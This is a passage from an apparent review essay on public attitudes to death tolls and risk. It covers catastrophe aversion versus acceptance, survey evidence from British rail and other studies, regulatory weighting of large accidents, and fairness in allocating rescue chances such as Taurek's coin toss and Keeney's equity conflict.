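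Other results are less consistent. Mata cites work by Kleber and colleagues in which people with better numerical skills cared more about shares, and work by Peters and colleagues in which those skills made no difference. He suggests that the findings conflict because careful thought reduces the preference for a high share only when choosing it would save fewer lives. But by his own account, the high share did save fewer lives in the problems Peters and colleagues used, so this doesn't explain their result. All of this evidence is also correlational, so we can't tell from it whether making people think for longer would change what they choose.

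### Death tolls people remember

Where people's concern about deaths does not rise in proportion to the toll, the pattern may not be a stable trait. Olivola and Sagara (2009) proposed that people judge a death toll by how it ranks among the tolls of other events they have come across. On this account, Olivola explains in an article for the British Academy, people become less sensitive to further deaths because they observe far more small accidents than large disasters. An event that kills 50 people outranks most events a person remembers, and one that kills 5,000 outranks only a few more.

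In a hypothetical example of how this affects risk attitudes, two people each choose between 50 certain deaths and an even chance of 100 deaths or none. Each remembers ten events and judges a death toll by the fraction of those events whose tolls it exceeds.

| Remembered tolls | 50 deaths | 100 deaths | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 45, 60, 200, 900 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Gamble |
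| 5, 20, 55, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95, 400 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 50 certain deaths |

The first person remembers mostly small accidents, so 50 deaths already seem nearly as bad as 100. Most of the events the second person remembers had between 50 and 100 deaths, so 100 deaths seem much worse than 50. Both people treat probabilities the same way, and neither has a particular view about how much a life is worth.

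This would explain why people in Olivola and Sagara's experiment made different risky choices after seeing different death tolls. The model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will be very shocking in a country like Britain, where mass deaths are rare, but that people there will hardly distinguish between larger ones. Where large disasters are more common, people should be more sensitive to the difference between them and so less willing to gamble. When Olivola and Sagara compared countries, they did find less risk seeking where large disasters are more common.

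The experiment is better evidence than the comparison between countries, since countries that suffer more disasters also differ in many other ways. Ranking explains the camp results no better than other curves that flatten as deaths increase, because it also implies that the last lives saved in a camp should count for much more than the first. But if recent examples can change the curve, measuring it in the week after a major earthquake may give a different result than measuring it in the same people a year later.

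## Surveys on one large accident and many small ones

If each further death in an accident matters less than the one before, one accident that kills 100 people is less bad than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Safety regulators have often assumed that the public considers the single large accident worse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept a greater total impact from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. According to Rheinberger and Treich, nuclear engineers in the 1970s inferred this attitude because the public was calm about everyday hazards but worried about possible disasters. Surveys that ask people directly to choose between the two have mostly not found this attitude.

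### When one risk is more catastrophic than another

Suppose two colleagues must fly to the same event, and each flight has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

| Travel plan | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Separate planes | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Each traveller has a 10% chance of dying under either plan. Flying together makes the middle outcome less likely and the two extremes more likely without changing the average number of deaths, so it is a mean-preserving spread of flying separately. Rheinberger and Treich call the more spread-out of two such distributions the more catastrophic one. People who prefer the less catastrophic distribution are catastrophe averse, those who prefer the more catastrophic one are catastrophe accepting, and those who are risk neutral about lives are indifferent.

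A mean-preserving spread always has a larger variance than the original distribution. The reverse isn't true, so for some pairs of risks with the same average, neither is more catastrophic than the other.

Either attitude can be sensible. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But in 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person has the same chance of surviving however the family divides up, but if they all take the same plane, it is very unlikely that some of them will have to mourn the others.

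Sharing a risk also changes things other than the number of deaths. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) compares three risks facing a group of 1,000 people. Each risk has one expected death a year. The last two columns follow from her probabilities.

| Risk to 1,000 people | Chance that nobody dies | Standard deviation of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | 37% | 1.0 |
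| A 1-in-10 chance that each person faces a separate 1-in-100 chance of dying | 90% | 3.2 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance that all of them die together | 99.9% | 31.6 |

People might dislike the risk of dying together because so many could die, or because a single chance event would decide everyone's fate when each person could have faced a separate one. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks the second reason may be easier to defend ethically, because the first seems to involve valuing a life more when many others are lost with it. Surveys about accidents rarely separate the two reasons, since a large accident usually involves both many deaths and a single chance event.

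### Deaths to the power gamma

Most proposals for weighing accidents, as Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) note in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, make the social cost of an accident depend on a power of the number of deaths. If d people die, the harm is

d^γ

When γ (gamma) is 1, every death counts the same. A person whose γ is above 1 is catastrophe averse, meaning that they consider each further death in an accident worse than the one before. A person whose γ is below 1 is catastrophe accepting, meaning that they consider each further death less bad than the one before. The table shows how many single-death accidents would be as bad as one larger accident.

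| γ | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 48 | 331 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 251 | 3,981 |

The value 0.84 comes from an experiment on road accidents in Rheinberger (2010), *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*. Someone with this curve would think one accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 accidents with one death each. But the experiment only asked about one to six deaths a year, so the figure of 48 relies on extending the curve far beyond the numbers participants saw. At six deaths the discount is modest, with one accident counting as 4.5 single-death accidents.

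The formula also applies to each accident separately, whereas a mean-preserving spread concerns the total number of deaths. If exactly 100 people will die next year, either in one accident or in 100 separate ones, the total is certain and so has no spread. A preference between the two cases then reflects a view about deaths that happen together rather than an attitude to risk.

### Surveys that found catastrophe acceptance

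Rheinberger and Treich's table of studies has 19 entries, some of which are separate tasks or groups from the same study. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, 3 as aversion and 3 as mixed. This tally overstates the strength of the evidence. Several entries come from the disease problem, where wording shifts the answers, or from ratings of programmes that save different shares of a group. They also count a 2007 example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as evidence of acceptance, although they discuss it only as a thought experiment. Of the nine entries on accidents and similar hazards, six show acceptance, two show aversion and one is mixed.

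In one survey, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

However, participants in the same 1984 research rated rare, large-scale events, such as nuclear accidents, as the most dangerous to society, according to *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022). An official who relied on these ratings would conclude that the public wants large accidents to take priority, but asking people about their priorities would lead to the opposite conclusion.

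The best-documented survey concerns the London Underground, where a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. The operator wanted to know whether to value preventing a death more highly if the death would occur in a large accident. In early 1994, researchers brought together 30 small groups of people who used both the Underground and cars. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports the individual answers of 222 people. Of these, 67% disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents, 20% agreed and 13% were neutral.

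Rheinberger and Treich describe the 67% who disagreed as people who thought separate accidents were worse. Disagreeing doesn't show this, because someone who thinks the two are equally bad should also disagree. The question also fixed the number of deaths, so it measured people's views on deaths that happen together, not their attitude to risk.

The next, more informative question was whether the Underground should spend its safety money on preventing 25 to 30 expected deaths over 25 years in large accidents or in small ones. Of the respondents, 46% chose the small accidents, 23% chose the large ones, and 31% thought the two schemes equally good. So catastrophe acceptance was twice as common as catastrophe aversion, but it wasn't the majority view.

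Anyone with a preference then said how many deaths in small accidents the Underground would have to prevent for the schemes to be equally good. The researchers first concluded from the average answer that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that a simple average of ratios is misleading. If half of a group values A twice as much as B and the other half values B twice as much as A, the average ratio of A's value to B's is 1.25, and so is the average ratio of B's value to A's.

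Their newer method gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compares the average scores. By this method, preventing a death in a large accident is worth 0.79 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. If a large accident kills between 10 and 30 people, this corresponds to a γ of 0.90 to 0.93, which is closer to neutrality than Rheinberger's estimate.

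Even this small difference partly reflected doubts about prevention rather than how bad people thought the deaths were. Many participants doubted that money could prevent large Underground accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. A person with this doubt could be strongly catastrophe averse and still vote to spend the money on small accidents. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) found that people valued Underground safety more than road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and not at all because of possible disasters.

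Later surveys about trains gave similar answers, with one exception. In 1998, only 20% of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. Researchers then asked 150 other people, including many regular rail users, and still only 23% agreed.

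The largest survey, which questioned 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online in 2006, is the exception. Respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-death train accident, and 1.11 times as much if the large accident involved a fire in a tunnel. Rheinberger and Treich's table omits this survey. If these accidents also killed 10 to 30 people, a ratio of 1.18 implies a γ of about 1.05 to 1.07. The best reading of the British surveys is that people value preventing deaths in large and small accidents almost equally, but disagree about which should count slightly more.

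Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) and Rheinberger both measured the curve with the trade-off method, in which probability weights cancel out. The earlier study covered up to 1,000 deaths and the later one up to 100. In both, most people's answers implied a γ below 1, meaning that each further death counted for less than the one before. This is hard to reconcile with the rescue experiments in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, where most people treated each further death as worse than the last. Those experiments used different scenarios and fitted the curve and the weights separately, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

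Carlsson and colleagues (2012) asked members of the public and public administrators about traffic safety in Sweden, using accidents with up to 200 deaths. Members of the public preferred avoiding frequent single-death accidents to avoiding rare large ones. The administrators were divided, with roughly 40% on each side and 20% without a preference.

### Surveys that found catastrophe aversion

Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, questioned 23 decision-makers from the Lyon area in France (Rheinberger and Treich report 22). The sample is small, but it included most of the people who made decisions about industrial hazards there.

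The officials had to state the probability at which an accident with 100 deaths would be as bad as a 10% chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A risk-neutral official would answer 1%, since both risks then have one expected death. An official with a γ of 1.2 would answer about 0.6%, because they would consider 100 deaths more than ten times as bad as 10. The officials also answered a similar question about 1,000 deaths, and their answers showed strong catastrophe aversion.

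Itaoka and colleagues (2006) studied what people would pay to reduce the risk of death from fossil fuel and nuclear power. They varied the probability of a catastrophic nuclear accident and the number of people it would kill (between 4,000 and 20,000). People responded to the number of deaths but not to the probability.

Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe aversion, but it could just as well be neglect of probability. A one-in-a-million chance of 20,000 deaths and a five-in-a-million chance of 4,000 deaths have the same expected number of deaths, but a person who ignores the probabilities will think the first risk is much worse. That person would look catastrophe averse without having any view about whether it is worse for people to die together.

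### Why the surveys disagree

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains much of the conflict between the findings. A nuclear accident is rare, frightening and outside people's control, while road accidents are familiar and drivers feel they can avoid them. This explanation fits the contrast between Itaoka's results and Rheinberger's.

British research gives the explanation less support. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) found that such perceptions affected people's priorities, but changed their trade-offs between deaths from different hazards much less than public policy implied. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that people dread train accidents more than road accidents but will hardly pay more to prevent them, possibly because the chance of dying in a train accident is so low. Nuclear power may provoke a stronger reaction than trains, but no survey described here compares a reactor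 accident with a less frightening accident of equal probability and death toll.

The size of the death toll is another possible explanation. The accidents in Itaoka's survey involved far more deaths than those in the other accident surveys, so we can't tell from the results whether people were responding to the reactor or to the toll. Large numbers alone don't seem to be enough, because most of Fischhoff's participants gambled even with 100,000 lives at stake.

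Answers also depend on who is asked, though not in a consistent pattern. Officials in Lyon were strongly averse, Swedish administrators were split, and the hazard experts in Rheinberger's experiments were no more averse than the lay people. Rheinberger and Treich note that the Lyon officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. An official who expects to lose their job after a disaster has a reason to avoid one that the public doesn't share.

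In questions after the experiment, Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be accountable for repeated small accidents, and they explained rare large ones as random events. If people die at the same junction every few months, the authorities have had plenty of warning. People who reason this way are judging the planner's conduct as well as the number of deaths, and they might reverse their preference if a large accident resulted from obvious negligence.

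Wording may also explain some of the catastrophe acceptance in these surveys. Accident surveys usually describe outcomes as deaths, and that wording makes people gamble in the disease problem. Experimenters have no obvious way to describe the outcomes as lives saved instead, because a rail accident has no fixed group at risk whose survivors they could count.

Probability weighting, however, should make people more averse to large accidents, because these are rare and people choosing between gambles over money usually give small probabilities too much weight. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that such weighting either doesn't apply to these choices or, more probably, is outweighed by other influences.

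### Sharing a risk with other people

Two newer experiments put participants in the position of a person at risk instead of a planner, and use losses of money or points instead of deaths. Their results can't be converted into a value of γ, but they show how people react when the only difference is whether others suffer the same loss.

Liang and colleagues combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house in one of three villages and earned points unless a disaster hit the house. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds and damaged 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck once in ten rounds and damaged 9%. A house in either risky village therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage in each round, and the amount of damage was the same.

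Over the whole game, players chose the village with rare, large disasters about as often as the one with common, small disasters (30% and 29% of the time, or 23% and 25% when the damage was more severe). Yet they were more likely to move away immediately after a large disaster than after a small one. Experiencing a disaster seems to produce a reaction that doesn't last or doesn't amount to a general preference. It would be reasonable to expect a similar reaction in a survey taken in the weeks after a real disaster, although the small change in answers after Ladbroke Grove suggests that such reactions don't always affect people's views on spending.

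Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave participants in Rome 20 euros each and a 5% chance of losing it, then asked how much they would pay to remove the risk. In one condition, the computer drew separately for each person, and in the other a single draw decided whether everyone lost the money. The 91 participants in the final sample would pay 2.21 euros on average to avoid the separate risk and 1.92 euros to avoid the shared one, or 13% less.

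The difference is statistically significant, but the reported test implies 100 participants, not 91, so the exact result is somewhat uncertain. Manghi and Di Cagno call the difference a shared burden effect and argue that people see a risk as less severe when others bear it too. People may also dislike being the only one who loses. In work reviewed by Rheinberger and Treich, Friedl and colleagues (2014) likewise found that people would pay more for insurance when their losses were independent of other people's.

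Both explanations concern how a loss feels to the person who suffers it, and a planner choosing for strangers might not count such feelings. The second part of the Rome study is even harder to interpret. Participants would pay more to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness than the risk of nuclear war, but the two risks differ in many ways besides the number of people affected.

### Disasters far larger than the surveys cover

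Most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's table concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. They may reveal little about extreme disasters, as Sunstein's thought experiment shows. He imagines three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths, and a government that can eliminate them at a given cost. The table gives the harm of each problem, calculated as its probability times d^γ.

| Problem | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
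|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people die for certain | 86 | 200 | 577 |
| An even chance that 400 people die or nobody does | 77 | 200 | 663 |
| A one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die | 9 | 200 | 9,146 |

With Rheinberger's estimate, the possible deaths of 200 million people get about a ninth of the weight of 200 certain deaths. With a γ of 1.2, they get about 16 times the weight of those 200 deaths. The two curves lead to opposite policies in this case, although they describe fairly moderate differences of opinion in the range that most surveys cover.

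Sunstein would give priority to saving the 200 million people. He argues that losing about two thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That is plausible, because a disaster of this size would also destroy much of what the survivors depend on. Courts and insurers can deal with the aftermath of a train crash, but they might not exist after a large asteroid impact. Survey participants who compare 30 deaths in one accident with 30 deaths in several have no reason to consider this, so we can't infer from their answers what they would say about a threat to a whole country.

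Sunstein also worries that people would in practice give the lowest priority to the one-in-a-million risk of 200 million deaths, because they tend to neglect very unlikely harms. If so, even asking them directly about such a risk would not show whether a low priority reflected a considered view about deaths that happen together or a failure to take in a chance that small.

### The extra weight in regulation

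Standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money. Many agencies nevertheless give large accidents extra weight. According to Rheinberger, they do this to reflect society's aversion to such accidents.

Several European countries use a frequency–number line, which sets the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least a given number of deaths. On logarithmic scales the line is straight, and its steepness corresponds to γ. If a regulator tolerates a fatal accident at a plant once in 100 years, it tolerates an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years when the steepness is 1, and once in a million years when it is 2.

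Evans and Verlander (1997) showed that this amounts to judging each option by the accident size at which it does worst relative to the line. Making accidents of every other size less frequent therefore doesn't improve the option's standing. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria have little theoretical basis.

From 1994, British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million where a hazard threatened many people who had little control over it, or where the risk was already high. In other cases, such as single-death accidents on platforms, it used the government's figure for roads, £715,330. The higher value was 2.8 times the lower one and came from experienced decision-makers' judgments about six factors, including catastrophic potential, dread and blame. The 2006 survey, the British result most favourable to extra weight for large accidents, supports a factor of only about 1.2 for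 accident size.

In 2003, partly because of the surveys, the Rail Safety and Standards Board dropped the distinction and adopted the road figure for all rail accidents. Some extra weight remains when the industry compares costs with benefits. The railway inspectorate's rule of thumb is a ratio of costs to benefits from 1 to 2 when the risk to each person is low and there is no danger of wider harm to society, and 3 when there is some danger of such harm.

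A regulator can justify giving large accidents extra weight because of that wider harm, without claiming that the public is catastrophe averse. The weight should then depend on how an accident would affect the survivors and their institutions, which the number of deaths indicates only roughly.

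## Allocation experiments on equal chances and expected survivors

In surveys about accidents, participants learn how many people will die and whether they will die together, but rarely who is in danger. That information matters when a rescuer can't save everyone. A hospital with one free intensive care bed, or a health service with too little vaccine, may have to choose between giving everyone the same chance and saving the largest expected number of people.

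### The coin, the greater number and the weighted lottery

Suppose a rescuer can reach either one drowning person or a group of five, all strangers. In his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek wrote that he would perhaps flip a coin. He denied that saving the five prevents a greater loss, because each person would lose only their own life, and nobody would lose five. Flipping a coin shows equal concern for all six people by giving each a 50% chance. Taurek said the same about a group of fifty.

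The usual reply is that five lives are worth five times as much as one. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have defended saving the greater number without adding lives together. They argue that when there is one person on each side, the two claims balance. If another person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer has made no difference to the decision, as if their life didn't count. Taurek could answer that the newcomer does count, because they get the same 50% chance as everyone else.

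A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives each group a chance of rescue in proportion to its size. In Jens Timmermann's version, the rescuer draws one of the six names and saves that person and anyone else who can be saved at the same time.

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.3 |
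| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The philosopher John Broome accepts that a lottery adds some fairness, but weighs this against the additional deaths it can cause. Flipping a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five results in two more deaths on average than saving the five, which he thinks is too many.

People who did not yet know which of the six places they would occupy would have a 50% chance of surviving under the coin, 72% under the weighted lottery and 83% if the rescuer always saved the group. So they would all have reason to agree in advance to save the greater number. But the person alone in the water already knows their place, so they don't have this reason to agree.

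As Bradley states it, Taurek's rule gives each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can also have. An invented case shows one difficulty with this rule. A boat has room for two people and can pick up either Ann and Bo or Bo and Cy. Ann and Cy can't both be saved, so the highest chance all three can share is 50%. The rule would therefore have the rescuer leave Bo behind half the time, even though the boat would have an empty seat. Timmermann's lottery avoids this because it saves Bo whichever name is drawn. Bradley rejects that lottery too, using an example of his own, and concludes that the rescuer should save the greater number.

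### Keeney's conflict

Ex ante fairness is equality of people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post fairness is equality of what happens to them. The economist Peter Diamond devised an example in 1967 that separates the two, and Rheinberger and Treich apply it to deaths. A coin toss decides the fate of two people in one of three ways:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Fair ex ante | Fair ex post |
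|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both live | Both die | Yes | Yes |
| B | Only the first lives | Only the second lives | Yes | No |
| C | Only the first lives | Only the first lives | No | No |

One person dies on average in each arrangement. Arrangement A is the most catastrophic, because the number of deaths is either zero or two. B and C both lead to exactly one death, so someone who looks only at the number of deaths can't tell them apart.

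In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion when people's risks are independent. The case of two people shows why. If they die independently with probabilities p and q, then

Both die: pq

Exactly one dies: p + q − 2pq

Neither dies: 1 − p − q + pq

Now move the two risks closer together while keeping their sum the same, which increases the product pq. The chance that both die and the chance that neither dies rise by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice that amount. The average number of deaths hasn't changed, so this is a mean-preserving spread. If u(d) is the value of an outcome with d deaths, making the risks more equal is an improvement only when

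u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)

which means that the chooser is risk seeking about lives. The same argument works for any two people in a larger group. Anyone who always prefers more equal risks, and whose preferences depend only on the number of deaths, must therefore be catastrophe accepting.

The difference in spread can be large. Compare one certain death among 100 people with an independent 1% risk for each of them:

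| | No deaths | One death | Two or more deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain death | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Independent 1% risks | 36.6% | 37.0% | 26.4% | 1 |

When the person certain to die is known in advance, that person bears the whole risk. If the risk is split equally among the group, and each person's risk is independent, there is a 26% chance that at least two people will die.

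The conflict between equal chances and a predictable number of deaths depends on people's risks being independent. If a lottery picks one victim from 100 people, everyone has the same 1% risk and exactly one person dies. Bernard and colleagues later confirmed that the conflict can disappear when people's risks are linked.

Planners often don't know how the risks are linked. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, extended Keeney's result to this case. They imagine three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough resources to protect two of them completely. If the planner protects two, exactly one building collapses. If the planner divides the resources equally, each building has a one-third chance of collapsing. The expected number of collapses is still one, but the chance of losing all three is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to one third. Blanchet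 and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model, a more equal division always leaves the planner more uncertain about the total loss. This is a form of ambiguity, because the planner knows each building's risk but not the probabilities of the different totals.

### One certain death or a hundred small risks

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested which side of Keeney's conflict people take. They asked whether the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group was as bad as an independent risk for each member. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of 118 people (85%) approved of the certain death in a group of 100. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 of 53 people (79%) preferred the independent risks.

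The gap is too large to be explained by chance. It may have arisen because people had different ideas about how the victim would be chosen. Someone who imagines a lottery sees a 1% risk for everyone under both options, so the options differ only in the spread of deaths. Someone who imagines the authorities handing over a particular person may reject the certain death as unfair, or as a kind of killing. Hammerton and colleagues interpreted their result as catastrophe aversion outweighing concern for equity, but if people had a lottery in mind, both options gave everyone equal chances and they didn't have to choose between the two concerns.

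Keller and Sarin also devised a problem in which the inequality is obvious. A disease threatens 100 islanders, 50 in the north and 50 in the south, and each has a 15% chance of dying without serum. A health officer has 3,000 milligrams of serum. Giving everyone 30 milligrams lowers each person's risk to 10%. Giving each northerner 60 milligrams lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. Either way, ten people die on average, and the risks are independent.

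Of the 53 participants, 52 chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence of catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses produce a more spread-out distribution of deaths. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, and such a small difference is unlikely to explain the choice. The participants almost certainly wanted to treat the islanders alike. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

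People's choices don't always match their judgments of fairness. In *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, Bian and Keller (1999) surveyed Chinese students and junior professionals. These participants judged fairness similarly to Keller and Sarin's American participants, but their choices did not follow their own fairness judgments. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking people to choose.

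Probability weighting offers a different account of how people feel about sharing a risk. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, consider one unit of harm that must fall on someone in a group of 100. They assume that each person's risk feels as large as its weighted probability, and add these up. With the weights for losses that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the totals are

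One person bears the whole risk: 1 × 1.00 = 1.00

Two people have a 50% risk: 2 × 0.454 = 0.91

Three people have a 33% risk: 3 × 0.349 = 1.05

Everyone has a 1% risk: 100 × 0.040 = 4.0

Spreading a risk over everyone looks worst because small probabilities feel larger than they are. Heidari and colleagues show that the total perceived risk is generally lowest when a few people share the risk and the rest are safe. They suggest that this helps explain policies such as the American military draft, which called men of one age first so that the others could stop worrying.

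The serum problem doesn't fit this account. With the same weights, the felt total is 17.0 deaths for equal doses and 16.4 for unequal ones, so the model predicts unequal doses. If weighting affected these participants at all, their preference for equal treatment overrode it.

### A test for everyone or a better test for half

In the serum problem, ten islanders die on average under both plans, so choosing equality doesn't reduce the expected number of survivors. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, tested a choice in which it does. A fixed budget could pay for a cheap colon cancer test for a whole population, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical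 decision making. Most participants who chose it gave fairness as their reason. Fewer thought that testing half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it.

It isn't obvious what kind of fairness people had in mind when they chose the cheap test for everyone. In Ubel's later account of the problem, *Outside the operating room*, a random draw decides which half of the population gets the better test. In a population of a million, each person's chance of being saved before the draw is 0.10% with the cheap test and 0.11% with the better one. Under either plan, everyone has the same chance as everyone else, so people who choose the cheap test are giving up lives for something other than equal chances of survival. They may object to the inequality after the draw, when half the population has a 0.22% chance and the other half has none.

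The follow-up experiments make even that explanation look incomplete. Ubel and his colleagues changed how many people each test could reach without changing the numbers of lives saved.

| Reach of the cheap test | Reach of the better test | Share choosing the cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% |

The cheap test reaches many more people in every row. The gap is still 50 percentage points in the second row, and in the third the cheap test still reaches twice as many people. But it loses about half of its support once it no longer reaches everyone. People seem to value complete coverage, much as they give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

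In another experiment, people answered the original version first, and 60% chose the cheap test. Ubel then told them that the number of eligible people had doubled, so the tests could reach only 50% and 25% of them. Almost nobody switched, although only 28% of people who saw this second version first had chosen the cheap test. Ubel calls such preferences "often disturbingly arbitrary". Some people may have kept their first answer just to be consistent, in which case their second answer is weak evidence of what they value.

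Other surveys find that people will give up some safety for equality. Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked about the risks of cancer and lung disease from environmental causes. The average respondent would accept a 22% higher average risk if everyone faced the same risk. Arroyos-Calvera, Covey and McDonald (2023), in *Are distributional preferences for safety stable?*, asked about contaminated water in a city with an East zone and a West zone. One policy would save 20 lives in the West, and another would save eight in each zone. People cared most about the number of lives saved, and nearly as much about equality. They were surveyed in 2017 and 2018, and their priorities had hardly changed when they were surveyed again in April 2020, early in the pandemic.

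In this survey, an "equal" policy saves the same number of people in both zones, which can conflict with making their risks equal. Each zone has 100,000 residents, and the contamination would kill 36 people in one and 24 in the other. When the West has the higher risk, saving 8 people in each zone leaves 28 deaths in the West and 16 in the East, a gap of 12. Saving 20 people in the West leaves 16 deaths there and 24 in the East, a gap of 8. The second policy saves more lives and makes the zones' risks more equal, but Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues score it as the least equal.

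### Resistance to the coin

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, found that most people don't welcome a coin toss between two patients with equally good claims, even though it would give both an equal chance. In their main scenario, an old woman and a young man need the only free place in intensive care after an accident. The man caused the accident, but he has more years ahead of him. One group of Dutch students judged whether either patient had the stronger case. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. The table shows the results for this and other dilemmas.

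| Dilemma | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Place in intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Place in intensive care, asked what is fair | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney for one of two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap is statistically significant only for the dilemmas about life and death. Making the decision less final didn't increase support for the coin. When the hospital had only one place, 31% chose the coin, compared with 29% when it had two places, one offering an 80% chance of survival and the other 40%. Making the patients more alike didn't increase support either. Students who read about two middle-aged women gave the coin an average rating of 3.0 on a scale from 0 (entirely unacceptable) to 10.

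Stressing the deadlock had more effect. In a new sample, 23% accepted the coin flip in the standard story. The share rose to 48% when neither doctor would give way, and to 40% when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea. Some people may therefore reject the coin flip because they hope more thought will produce a reason to choose one option.

Someone who finds two arguments equally strong and then picks a patient isn't necessarily inconsistent, since they may think it acceptable for the doctor to save either one. But Keren and Teigen report that people reject the coin when they agree that both patients should have the same chance, which is harder to defend. They found that people dislike a coin more than random choice in general, so part of the resistance may be to the coin itself. A coin suggests gambling, and many people think that a doctor should take responsibility for the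 decision.

If most people won't toss a coin to choose between two patients, their refusal to toss one in Taurek's case of one person against five is weak evidence that they care about how many people are saved.

The kidney dilemma also sets equal chances against expected survivors. Robert has an 85% chance of a successful transplant, and John, who is seven years younger, has a 75% chance. Giving Robert the kidney would produce 0.85 successful transplants on average, and flipping a coin would produce 0.80. Robert was the most popular choice, but only 45% of participants chose him. The 29% who chose John may have been counting years of life instead of lives.

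### What people do after the draw

A lottery gives people equal chances only if everyone accepts the result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports on lotteries in which one of two poor Kenyan families would receive a real $10 donation. A computer divided ten of each lottery's 20 tickets between the families, and a student in California divided the other ten.

When the computer gave family A eight tickets and family B two, for example, most students gave two of their own tickets to A and eight to B, so that each family had ten. Some students then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had given out. B held eight of those ten, and the students were unexpectedly allowed to divide them again.

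In the main version, students revised 68.3% of their choices. Across four versions, the most common pattern, at 44.3%, was to equalise the total first and then change to five tickets each. Only 17.2% equalised the total and left it alone. (Andreoni and colleagues call the revised split ex post fair, though it still equalises chances and not outcomes, since only one family can win.)

A student who always revises in this way doesn't give the families equal chances overall. In the example, family A wins with probability

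½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65

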